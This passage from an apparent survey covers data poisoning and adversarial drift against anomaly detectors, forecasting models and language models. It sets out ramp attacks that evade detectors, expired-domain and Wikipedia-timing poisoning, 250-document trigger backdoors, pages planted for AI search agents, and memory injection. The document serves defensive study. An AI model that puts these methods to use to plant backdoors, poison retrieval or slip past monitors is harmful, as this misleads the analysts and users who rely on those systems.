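| 200 | 5.0 | alarm already raised | just under 0.5 |

In general, a ramp stays hidden if its slope is no more than k times the baseline's weight on each new reading. Lowering that weight to 0.01 would only slow the adversary down, because a ramp of 0.005 per step would still go unnoticed and would move the data by 5 standard deviations in 1,000 steps. With real, noisy data, the adversary would have to climb more slowly, because random variation would sometimes push the sum over the alarm level. A fixed baseline catches any lasting ramp that takes the data beyond the allowance, but it also keeps raising alarms over the new port's ferries.

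Comparing windows detects a ramp better when the windows are long. On this ramp, the averages of two adjacent 20-step windows differ by 0.5 standard deviations, while those of two adjacent 100-step windows differ by 2.5. But detection helps only if someone investigates why the data moved. If the software responds by discarding the older data and adapting, the adversary still gets the baseline they wanted.

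Faking a trend takes much less data. Suppose the readings have been steady and the adversary suddenly raises them by 2 standard deviations. Even with the moving baseline, the sum rises to 1.5, 2.9, 4.2 and 5.4, and the alarm sounds on the fourth false reading. By then, the baseline has moved by only 0.37. But if the alarm triggers training on the most recent data, those four readings may make up much of the new model's training data.

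Both examples assume that the adversary controls every reading, as when each reading is a daily total that they can inflate.

### Slow poisoning of a network monitor

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports one of the early experiments on a slow ramp. The target was a detector that measured traffic every five minutes on the links of Abilene, a research network that connected 12 hubs across the United States. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a few patterns can describe most of it. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, to find the four strongest patterns. It then subtracted them from new measurements and raised an alarm if a lot of traffic was left over.

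The adversary planned to flood a victim with traffic along one route. In the week before, while the detector was collecting training data, they sent junk traffic along the same route from a single compromised hub. The detector used PCA, which finds the directions in which data varies most, so the adversary added the most junk when traffic was already heavy, to exaggerate the swings. The detector then learned to treat large swings on that route as normal and did not flag the flood.

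On clean data the detector missed 4% of floods. Junk that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10% raised this to 24%. The adversary did better by increasing the volume gradually, by 5% from week to week, which made the detector miss half of all floods after three weeks. Using more than four patterns did not help.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) proposed a detector called ANTIDOTE as a repair. It replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation is about 44. The median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the median of those distances, which is the median absolute deviation, is 1. It would still be 1 if the last reading were a million. An adversary needs to control half the data to move this measure as far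 as they like. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm threshold from medians.

With the same amount of junk traffic, floods evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded the original detector. ANTIDOTE also resisted gradual attacks. When junk traffic grew by 15% a week, evasion rose for a few weeks and then fell, because ANTIDOTE recognized more and more of the junk and excluded it from training. Growth of 2% a week was more effective over time, but after ten weeks fewer than 20% of floods evaded ANTIDOTE, compared with more than 50% for the original detector.

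Two features of the tests favoured ANTIDOTE. First, the strongest attack on the original detector, in which the adversary knew the traffic on every link in advance, was the weakest against ANTIDOTE, but the researchers had optimized it against PCA and did not design a new one for ANTIDOTE. Second, they ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic with no natural drift. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the original detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attack.

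### A slow attack that mostly failed

Some detectors that retrain on live data withstand gradual poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked a detector for industrial plants that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The detector raises an alarm when the network rebuilds a set of sensor readings badly, because this means the readings don't fit the patterns it has learned.

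The adversary in these experiments had taken over a sensor and knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. The aim was, for example, to report that a full tank was nearly empty so that the pumps would make it overflow. Because the detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, the adversary had to approach the false value in small steps, each of which the current model would accept. Kravchik and Shabtai tried a simple method that moved part of the way towards the target each time, and a slower one that worked out how each false reading would change the network's weights.

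In one set of tests on an artificial wave with an amplitude of 1, the largest attack that could be hidden had a size of 0.4, and hiding it took more false examples than there were honest ones in the training set. When the detector worked with short, overlapping stretches of data, as real detectors usually do, neither method could hide a significant attack that pushed the signal above its normal peak.

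They then used recordings from a small water treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. None of the ten sensor attacks they selected could be hidden at full size. Four went undetected once they reduced the false readings to between about a third and 70% of their original size. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of these. The fourth had been too small to set off the alarm even without poisoning, and a lower threshold stopped it.

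Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that physics protects the plant. A tank's water level depends on the flow into it, so a model that has learned this relationship can't easily be trained to treat a false level as normal without also raising alarms over genuine data. The neural network was also small, which made it hard for the adversary to change one response without changing others. Abilene's links were related too, but junk traffic actually travels over them, so it appears on every link along its route. In the strait, a false radio position is hard to reconcile with radar, but there is no physical measurement to check a rise in hostile news articles against.

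### False drift in data streams

Korycki and Krawczyk studied adversaries who want to interfere with a system's adaptation to change. They distinguish isolated false points from a coherent false pattern. Isolated points are single examples with wrong labels or altered values, possibly from many sources. They don't set off a drift alarm, but they can distort what the model learns about a real change. A coherent pattern consists of many similar false examples, such as a fleet of invented trawlers that all fish in the same new place. Filters that remove outliers will miss it because each false example has plenty of similar neighbours.

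Korycki and Krawczyk describe three harms. The first is needless adaptation, in which a false pattern arrives while the world is stable and the system replaces a good model with a worse one. The second is blocked adaptation, in which an adversary sends examples that contradict a real change while it is happening. The third is a wasted labelling budget. Where experts have time to label only a few examples, the software sends them the ones that look new, which include the false ones. Even if the experts recognize every fake, checking them takes time they needed for real events.

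Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector to resist these attacks. Like the autoencoder in the water plant, its neural network (a restricted Boltzmann machine) learns to rebuild incoming data. The detector tracks the trend in the rebuilding error across small batches and signals drift when the trend in one batch doesn't help to predict the trend in the next. To guard against poisoned data, it limits how far extreme examples can change the network's weights and switches off inputs that fit a model of noise.

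The detector was tested on 12 streams of between one million and 9.6 million examples. Software generated six of the streams, and the others came from real sources such as network intrusions, infected household devices and laboratory sensors. Isolated poison consisted of random wrong labels on between 5% and 25% of the examples. Coherent poison consisted of between 10 and 100 artificial patterns, each with 250 examples, inserted into the stream. Five existing detectors were tested against the same attacks, all paired with the same type of classifier.

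The existing detectors coped when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, but at higher levels the classifier's accuracy often approached that of random guessing. Coherent patterns drove it below random guessing, even though 100 patterns of 250 examples make up at most about 2.5% of any stream. The damage from each pattern must have lasted much longer than the pattern itself, which fits the idea that the false data dominated the training of replacement models.

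The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams in every condition. The table compares its average robustness scores across the streams with those of the best of the five existing detectors. In the tests with few labels, the detectors had labels for 5% to 30% of examples.

| Type of poison | Labels | Best existing detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | all | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Isolated | few | 0.56 | 0.74 |
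| Coherent | all | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Coherent | few | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The scores are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define them as the fraction of performance lost to poisoning, which would make a high score bad, but they treat high scores as good. Their formula for combining the five poisoning levels also couldn't produce a score above 0.2. Their description of the accuracy curves supports the ranking of the detectors, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between scores.

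They also tested the network with one or both safeguards removed. Against coherent patterns, the average score was 0.35 with neither safeguard, 0.48 with only the limit on extreme examples, 0.60 with only the noise gate, and 0.70 with both. The limit on extreme examples helped more against isolated points. Without safeguards the network did only slightly better than the existing detectors, so its robustness doesn't come simply from using a neural network.

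*Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether an ordinary drift alarm can alert an operator to poisoning under way. It used data from networks of connected devices and a popular drift detector called EDDM, which tracks how close together a classifier's errors fall. None of the drift alarms coincided with a poisoned example when labels were flipped, and few did when noise was added. In one case with a poisoning rate of 0.4, the detector raised 24 alarms for an undefended model, and only one fell on a poisoned example. An exact match is a strict test, since errors can take time to build up into an alarm. Still, an operator who inspected only the examples that set off the alarms would have found almost none of the poisoned examples.

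### When stronger attacks backfire

The existing detectors that Korycki and Krawczyk tested did worse as the poison increased, but in systems with several parts, too much manipulation can work against the adversary. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied a system that sorts software files into harmful and harmless. A classifier judges each file, and a separate drift detector picks out the files least like the training data. In most of the experiments, a human analyst then inspects the 500 files least like that data from a month's intake of several thousand. To succeed, a harmful file has to pass as harmless and also stay off the analyst's list.

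The adversary knew 10% of the training data and built imitation models to practise on. They could add things to a file, such as unused space, but couldn't remove anything because that might stop the file from working. In tests against the classifier alone on a collection of Windows files, the success rate rose from 78% for the smallest changes to 100% for the largest.

The result was different with a drift detector called CADE, which measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class. Beyond a certain size, further changes made the files look unlike anything in the training data, and the combined success rate fell. Another detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from the boundary between harmful and harmless. Extreme changes can move a file far past this boundary, which makes it look like a typical harmless file. The best attack strength therefore depends on the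 detector.

Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with poisoning. Their adversary planted a backdoor by adding a trigger to harmless, correctly labelled files in the training data, so that any harmful file with the same trigger would pass as harmless. On the Windows files, 100 poisoned files, less than half a percent of the training set, were enough to fool the classifier every time. But with a drift detector based on an autoencoder, adding more poisoned files could lower the combined success rate. The autoencoder has to tell the poisoned files apart to rebuild them. As their number grows, there is too little room for them near the centre of the harmless class, so the autoencoder moves files with the trigger farther out.

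This protection is accidental, and it depends on the size of the network. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered files from the harmless centre increased from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder and the same adversary, the distance fell slightly. An adversary who knows about the effect can also use less poison.

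### What benchmark streams leave out

Korycki and Krawczyk injected poisoned data into existing streams because there was no real benchmark for adversarial drift. This lets researchers compare detectors under identical conditions, but the random label flips aren't meant to hide a particular event, and the artificial patterns don't change when a detector catches them. Wang and Chaudhuri chose each alteration for its effect on the learner, and their attacks did more damage than flipping labels. A detector that works against random flips may therefore fail against an adversary who has studied it.

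Such streams are also a poor test of hiding. Korycki and Krawczyk's false patterns arrive in blocks and their wrong labels are scattered at random, so neither resembles a ramp that rises a little every day. In some of their real streams, nobody knows when the genuine changes occurred. The researchers judged the drift detectors by the classifier's accuracy, which doesn't directly show how many real changes a detector missed or how many false ones it accepted.

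Most of the benchmark tests also provide the right answer, or label, for every example, and even the tests with few labels provide at least one in twenty. A warning system for the strait, by contrast, might wait years to learn what an attack looks like in its data.

### Attacks on forecasts

An adversary can also fake or hide a trend in a forecast without changing the forecasting model, by altering the recent readings it uses as input. The model then extends this false history into the future. This is an evasion attack, so its effect ends once the false readings drop out of the model's input, unless the system later trains on them.

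*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) describes experiments with such attacks on large, general-purpose forecasting models. In an untargeted attack, the adversary looks for the changes that make the forecast as wrong as possible. In a targeted attack, the adversary chooses a false forecast and looks for changes that bring the model's forecast close to it. The researchers create the false forecast by stretching and shifting the model's own forecast, so that a flat line might become a gentle rise. They limit how many readings the adversary may alter and by how much. The size limit grows with the variance of the data, so the adversary can make larger changes to an erratic series.

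According to *Fre-CW* (2025), researchers adapted most of these attacks from earlier work on images. Unlike an image, the input to a forecasting model is a window that moves forward with time. If the window covers 30 days, the ship count for 1 May appears in 30 successive windows. An attack designed separately for each window might need that count to be 12 in one window and 9 in the next, which no single false report can achieve. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that this makes earlier attacks impractical on real data. It requires each reading to have the same false value in every window, and finds that attacks on leading forecasting models still work under that constraint.

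*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) drops another unrealistic assumption, that the adversary can store the whole history and tamper at every step. Its adversary works as the data arrives, with limited memory, and alters data only when the model is confident and the expected error is largest. At its most effective, the attack multiplied the forecasting error by 2.42 while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. Checking a random sample of readings would miss most of the altered ones.

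Weather forecasting provides the clearest examples of both faking and hiding. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) attacked GenCast, which the researchers considered the best AI weather model at the time. Altering the observations in ways that looked like natural noise made GenCast predict extreme events that were not coming, at many places and dates. Other changes removed correct predictions of extreme weather. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) steered an AI weather model towards forecasts they had chosen by making small changes to its starting conditions. Both attacks require altering the model's input, which is harder than publishing a false article because weather models draw on observations from many sources.

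Unlike a false weather forecast, a false warning of an attack may not come to light when the day arrives. If the coastguard sends out its boats and no flotilla appears, the staff can't easily tell whether the data was false or the boats scared the flotilla away, so they may not know how to label that day when the system next trains.

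## Experiments on language models that learn from or look up web pages

Forecasting models take in numbers, but much of the news about the strait arrives as text. Suppose the staff use a language model to summarise each day's reports and explain why the risk score rose. The model's supplier trained it on a vast amount of web text and occasionally releases a new version trained on newer text. Between releases, the tool searches for documents when an analyst asks a question, and may keep notes from one session to the next.

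False text can enter by each of these routes. A falsehood in the training data has no effect until the next training run, as with the system's own risk model. A planted page can change an answer as soon as a search finds it, and a false note in the tool's memory can remain after the page it came from is gone.

### Getting false material into training data

Most research on data poisoning assumes an adversary has already placed false examples in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways for an outsider to put them there.

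One attack uses expired web domains. Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on a collection has to download the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and an adversary can buy them and put up different pictures. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

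To test whether people still downloaded old image collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten collections, served no pictures, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the damage on their own computers by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a copy of LAION-400M, leaving the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy to match images with text gave the target image the adversary's chosen label in 60% of cases.

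The other way uses Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Developers work from periodic copies of the site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copying software reached it. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, the software copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Since about a third of the reversions they studied took more than an hour, they estimated that an adversary with good timing could have got false edits into 6.5% of English articles. The median for other languages was 8.2%.

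The researchers made no edits, and Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an adversary interested in one strait needs to alter only a handful of articles, and can choose ones that few editors watch.

Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. In one collection, the only domain that fitted the pattern of an attack belonged to a speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement. The maintainers of six collections have since published file fingerprints that users can check to detect swapped images.

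### What 250 documents did

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in a model's training data mattered far more than their share of it. Researchers had previously described the strength of a training attack by the attacker's share of the data. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous number of documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The larger models generally trained on more text.

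The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. After training, the researchers gave the models ordinary text with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the models' continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly degraded.

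Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Training on 100 poisoned documents did not have this effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The models had learned to write gibberish after one phrase, and they wrote normally without it. Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and found that success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

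None of these experiments changed what a model will state as fact about the world. The averaging detector helps to explain why that could be harder. Honest points keep pulling the detector's centre back toward the truth, so the attacker's share of the data limits how far the centre can move. Trigger phrases avoid this limit because honest documents don't contain them, so adding more honest documents barely weakens the model's learned response. But a false claim that a ferry company is a front for the navy would compete with every honest article about the company. The number of false documents needed would probably grow with the number of honest articles, though Souly and colleagues didn't test this. For a company that almost nobody has written about, 250 false documents might be more than enough.

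The distinction also explains why these results don't contradict those of Halder and colleagues, who found that damage depended on the share of data that was poisoned. They measured how much worse a model became at predicting ordinary text, where clean and poisoned examples do compete.

An adversary in the strait could still use a trigger such as a ship's name, which would make the tool fail whenever that ship appeared in a report. The analyst would notice gibberish, so a backdoor that produced a calm, plausible summary would be more dangerous. This work does not show how many documents such a backdoor would require.

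It is also uncertain how long such a backdoor lasts. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language switch slowly weakened, at rates that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which companies teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's leading models.

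### Planting text where a search will find it

For an adversary who wants to change one answer quickly, retrieval is a more useful target than training data. An early attack called PoisonedRAG showed that a few false texts in a document collection could make a system return the attacker's answer to a chosen question. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that such studies generally assume the attacker can write to the collection. That assumption is unrealistic for a private archive. Anyone can publish on the open web, but the attacker cannot be sure that a search will return the page.

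One study examined deep-research agents, which break a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. For most of the 11 topics, related questions kept leading to some of the same pages, many of which the public can add to, such as Reddit threads. Running many searches therefore may not dilute the effect of a single false page. In a group of 11 questions comparing products, one agent retrieved the same YouTube video every time.

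To avoid polluting the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. Whenever the results included a chosen page, they added about 13 words to its snippet, recommending a nonexistent product or service. They ran 176 questions through three open-source agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The chosen page came up in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports from those runs mentioned the fake product or service. For the agent Co-STORM, the page came up in 61% of runs and half of those reports mentioned the fake product or service, so the attack worked in 31% of all runs.

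Shorter texts were less convincing. In a test on one topic, eight words were enough to get the page cited but often not to get the invention mentioned. When the false text was placed at the end of a full Reddit thread, where it made up at most 4% of the words, the agent still mentioned the invention in 30–53% of the runs in which it received the text.

The results also depended on the subject. Agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30% of the reports by agents that had seen it. For weight-loss supplements, hardly any public threads recurred, so the attacker had almost nothing to target. By the same logic, the strait tool would be most exposed if a single ship-spotters' forum turned up in every search about local traffic.

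Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov couldn't intercept searches inside commercial products, so they only examined which sources those products cited. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's product may therefore be much harder to influence through forums, though pages an agent reads but doesn't cite can also influence it.

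### Whether the page is found

Simulations can't show whether a real search engine would pick up a new page. In June 2026, Underhill reported in *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* that researchers had found ways to influence AI answers by manipulating public web content. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing pages so that AI search tools will use them. Two academic papers from October 2026 measured how often planted pages are picked up on the live web.

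Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable information. They made up 56 harmless claims, such as a definition for the invented term "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked three AI products about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical wording, and collected 504 answers. They counted an attack as successful if the answer cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source.

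The overall success rate was 31%, but it depended heavily on where the page was.

| Where the page was | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Perplexity Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established domain, more than six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Writing style made much less difference. Pages with statistics, citations and an early summary did no better than pages without them, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

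Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, reached a similar conclusion about location using a different method. They first recorded which sites ten AI search products cited most often, then tried to publish on those sites as ordinary users. Of 22 publishing platforms, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. In all five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site appeared in AI answers before a similar article on a rarely cited one. On the best of the rarely cited sites, it took 20 posts to get any response, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got none within a week.

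An adversary can also pay someone who already has suitable accounts. The researchers paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an imaginary research technique. The firm published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and within another hour the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated invented details from it. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

Liu and colleagues also found that deleting a page doesn't always end the attack. They took down all the articles from their main experiment after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more. Doubao cited the deleted material throughout, perhaps from stored copies. An analyst who gets a false page removed should therefore check that the tool has stopped using it.

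### Whether other sources contradict it

Invented subjects make results easier to interpret, because any later mention must come from the planted page. They also make the attacker's task unusually easy, since nothing on the web contradicts the page. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues published nine articles on each of three subjects with different amounts of competition. The percentages below cover answers from the day each product first cited a planted article until the end of the first week.

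| Subject | Products that cited an article | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a much-discussed subject | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

These figures leave out the days before the first citation and the products that never cited an article. Across the whole week and all ten products, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

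The pattern is consistent with honest material crowding out false material, but the test covered only one subject of each kind, and the questions differed as well. When the researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, one got no response and the others varied widely. A citation also doesn't show that an answer repeats the article's contents, since an answer about a much-discussed subject may list a planted page among its sources while taking its substance from elsewhere.

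Guerra and colleagues found that false claims attached to a recent event were the most likely to succeed, and claims phrased as conspiracies the least likely. They suggest that search tools favour fresh pages and that loaded questions make models more cautious, but they didn't test either explanation. If the preference for fresh pages is the reason, a tool for warning of attacks is at a disadvantage, because analysts rely on it most in the first hours of a crisis, when there is little reliable coverage. In their test, Guerra and colleagues assume that someone has already led the user to ask about the planted claim. In the strait, an adversary could do this by planting the name of an imaginary naval exercise in a few news reports and waiting for an analyst to look it up.

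### Whether newer models resist

A model can read a false page and still reject it. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reported on a test in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Models can often find published rebuttals of stories like these. An invented subject has no rebuttals, so the best a model can do is point out that only one source supports the claim.

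The products that Guerra and colleagues tested gave 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, and only 40 of these carried a warning or expressed doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 answers, passed on the material without either. That 22% is a better estimate of the danger than the headline figure of 31%, which counts an answer as a success for the attacker even if it warns the user about the page.

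Sceptical wording made a warning more likely. ChatGPT added one to 54% of affected answers when the user expressed doubt, compared with 21% when the question was neutral. But sceptical wording didn't reliably stop the page from appearing. After allowing for other factors, the researchers found no significant difference between the three products in how often a page appeared.

The problem therefore doesn't seem limited to older models such as GPT-4o-mini. But none of these web experiments ran the same attack on successive versions of one model, so they can't show whether resistance is improving. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for defences against misleading pages, found existing safeguards largely ineffective.

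### False notes in memory

Memory gives a planted page a way to influence answers long after the search that found it. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes the process as a loop. Before session t, the software reads the memory left by the previous session and picks out notes that bear on the new task:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Here xₜ is the task, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory, ρ is the retrieval method and cₜ is the set of notes the model receives. When the session ends, the software updates the memory from the record of everything that happened, τₜ:

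Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ).

U stands for whatever the software does to write notes, such as extracting facts or merging new notes with old ones. If the model read a false page during the session, the page's text is part of τₜ and may enter the memory. The next session can then begin with a false note, and its record may produce more false notes without further action by the adversary.

The earlier paper *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* introduced an attack that requires only typing queries, as any user can. It reported that over 95% of attempts got false material into the agent's memory and that over 70% changed the agent's behaviour on most data sets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the tests largely took place in idealised or controlled settings.

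Later work supports the basic finding and shows that vulnerability depends heavily on how the memory works. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found corruption rates between 55% and 67%. Accuracy on clean material stayed above 91%, so an operator who checked only ordinary performance would have noticed little wrong. Memories that stored passages intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising the passages weakened the attack somewhat, and breaking them into separate facts weakened it more. Material from tools or other agents did more damage than material typed by a user, which is a concern for analytic systems that constantly read outside sources.

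*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, and found that planted instructions could influence a later session in both. HERMES was much more vulnerable because it writes to its memory more freely and loads what it has stored at the start of every session without checking it. Both features also help an agent with long projects, since the user doesn't have to repeat things.

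*Hidden in Memory* (2026) includes tests on widely used commercial assistants. The attack planted the intended false memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures measure only whether the false memory was stored, and it does no harm until the assistant retrieves it and acts on it.

Separate experiments tested the whole attack, from planting a false memory to its effect on the model. When the later question was close to the subject of the false memory, attacks on the model's general behaviour succeeded 41–74% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks meant to make an agent take a particular action succeeded 3–66% of the time. When the later question was about something else, neither kind succeeded more than 5% of the time. In the tests involving actions, the software retrieved the false memory for 94–98% of related questions but only 13–18%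 of distant ones. Models that used the memory often worked it into an answer that otherwise did what the user had asked, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

An analyst who asks an assistant about the same strait every morning is more exposed to a false memory about that strait than someone who asks about recipes one day and tax the next. Most of the second person's questions will have little to do with any one false memory.

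## Recorded cases and surveys of practitioners

In a laboratory, researchers know which data is false because they made it. After a real attack, investigators have to work out what the adversary did, and often only the system's owner has the records to check. In some recorded cases, nobody disputes that the data was false, but its effect on the software can only be guessed. In others, the output was plainly wrong, but nobody has shown that anyone caused it.

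### A chatbot that talked to strangers

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that conversed with people on Twitter. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, the company suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who exploited a vulnerability. The problem was easy to notice because Tay posted its abuse in public.

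The method of attack is less clear. PCWorld reported that Microsoft's Peter Lee apologised without explaining it. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me", and that Tay both parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Only the learning would count as data poisoning, because a learned phrase can turn up later in a conversation with somebody else, while parroting affects one tweet. Lee said that AI systems feed off their interactions with people, which suggests that Tay learned from them. Some users suspected Microsoft staff of editing the tweets, because several replies about one controversy were almost identical.

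Microsoft's own account establishes that users manipulated what Tay said, but it is a plausible inference that they changed what it had learned. Tay is nonetheless a standard example of poisoning, and Hershkovitz uses it to show how quickly live conversation can change a model's behavior.

### A hijacked news account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. KQED reported that the main US share indexes fell about 1% within minutes, and Reuters estimated that the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government, with a conspiracy that included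 the false tweet.

The hackers had taken over the agency's real account, a trusted source, so their message would have passed a check on its origin.

Whether the tweet fooled any software is disputed. Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, attributes the crash to sophisticated algorithms, based on its speed. Trading programs that read the news did exist. According to Fortune (2013), Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that let computers score words as good or bad for the market, and one supplier had let clients feed tweets into their trading programs since 2009.

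But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that the first high-frequency trading firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Their programs usually respond within thousandths of a second, and most act only on specific events such as the monthly jobs figures. He concluded that people sold first and that programs built to follow the market then sold too, perhaps faster than usual because they had already detected the bad news. The timing is good evidence that news-reading software didn't start the crash, though it doesn't rule out a slower program among the early sellers.

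If Hunsader is right, much of the software received only accurate data. It read real prices, which had fallen because people believed a lie, so a filter on the news feed would not have protected it. The same could happen in the strait. If a false rumour of mines made merchant captains turn back, the radar would correctly show an empty sea, and the warning system would raise its risk score.

### False readings and winning bets

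Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events, settled bets on the daily high temperature in Paris using a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's reading jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April 2026 and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. On the second evening the air had been cooling from a high of 18.8°C when the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes.

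NPR reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) that one trader bet $119 that the day's high would exceed about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The French analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager and that no other station in the area had recorded the spike. The trader then deleted the account.

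Members of a French weather forum, other traders and the meteorologist Ruben Hallali independently questioned the readings. Hallali watches the station closely because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. Météo-France's technicians examined the data and the station, and the service filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering. Forum users guessed that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. Police were still investigating in late April 2026, so tampering was a strong inference at that point but had not been established.

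Humidity at the station fell sharply at about the same time. Relative humidity falls when air warms, whatever the source of the heat, so the station's two instruments would have given consistent readings even if someone had heated them with a hairdryer. Only readings from other stations contradicted the temperature. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, so its bets still depend on a single location.

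In the other case, the source was an interactive map of the front lines in Ukraine, published by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. ISW (2025) acknowledged that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" to the map on the night of 15–16 November 2025, and said it had removed the edit before the next day's work began. The statement doesn't mention betting.

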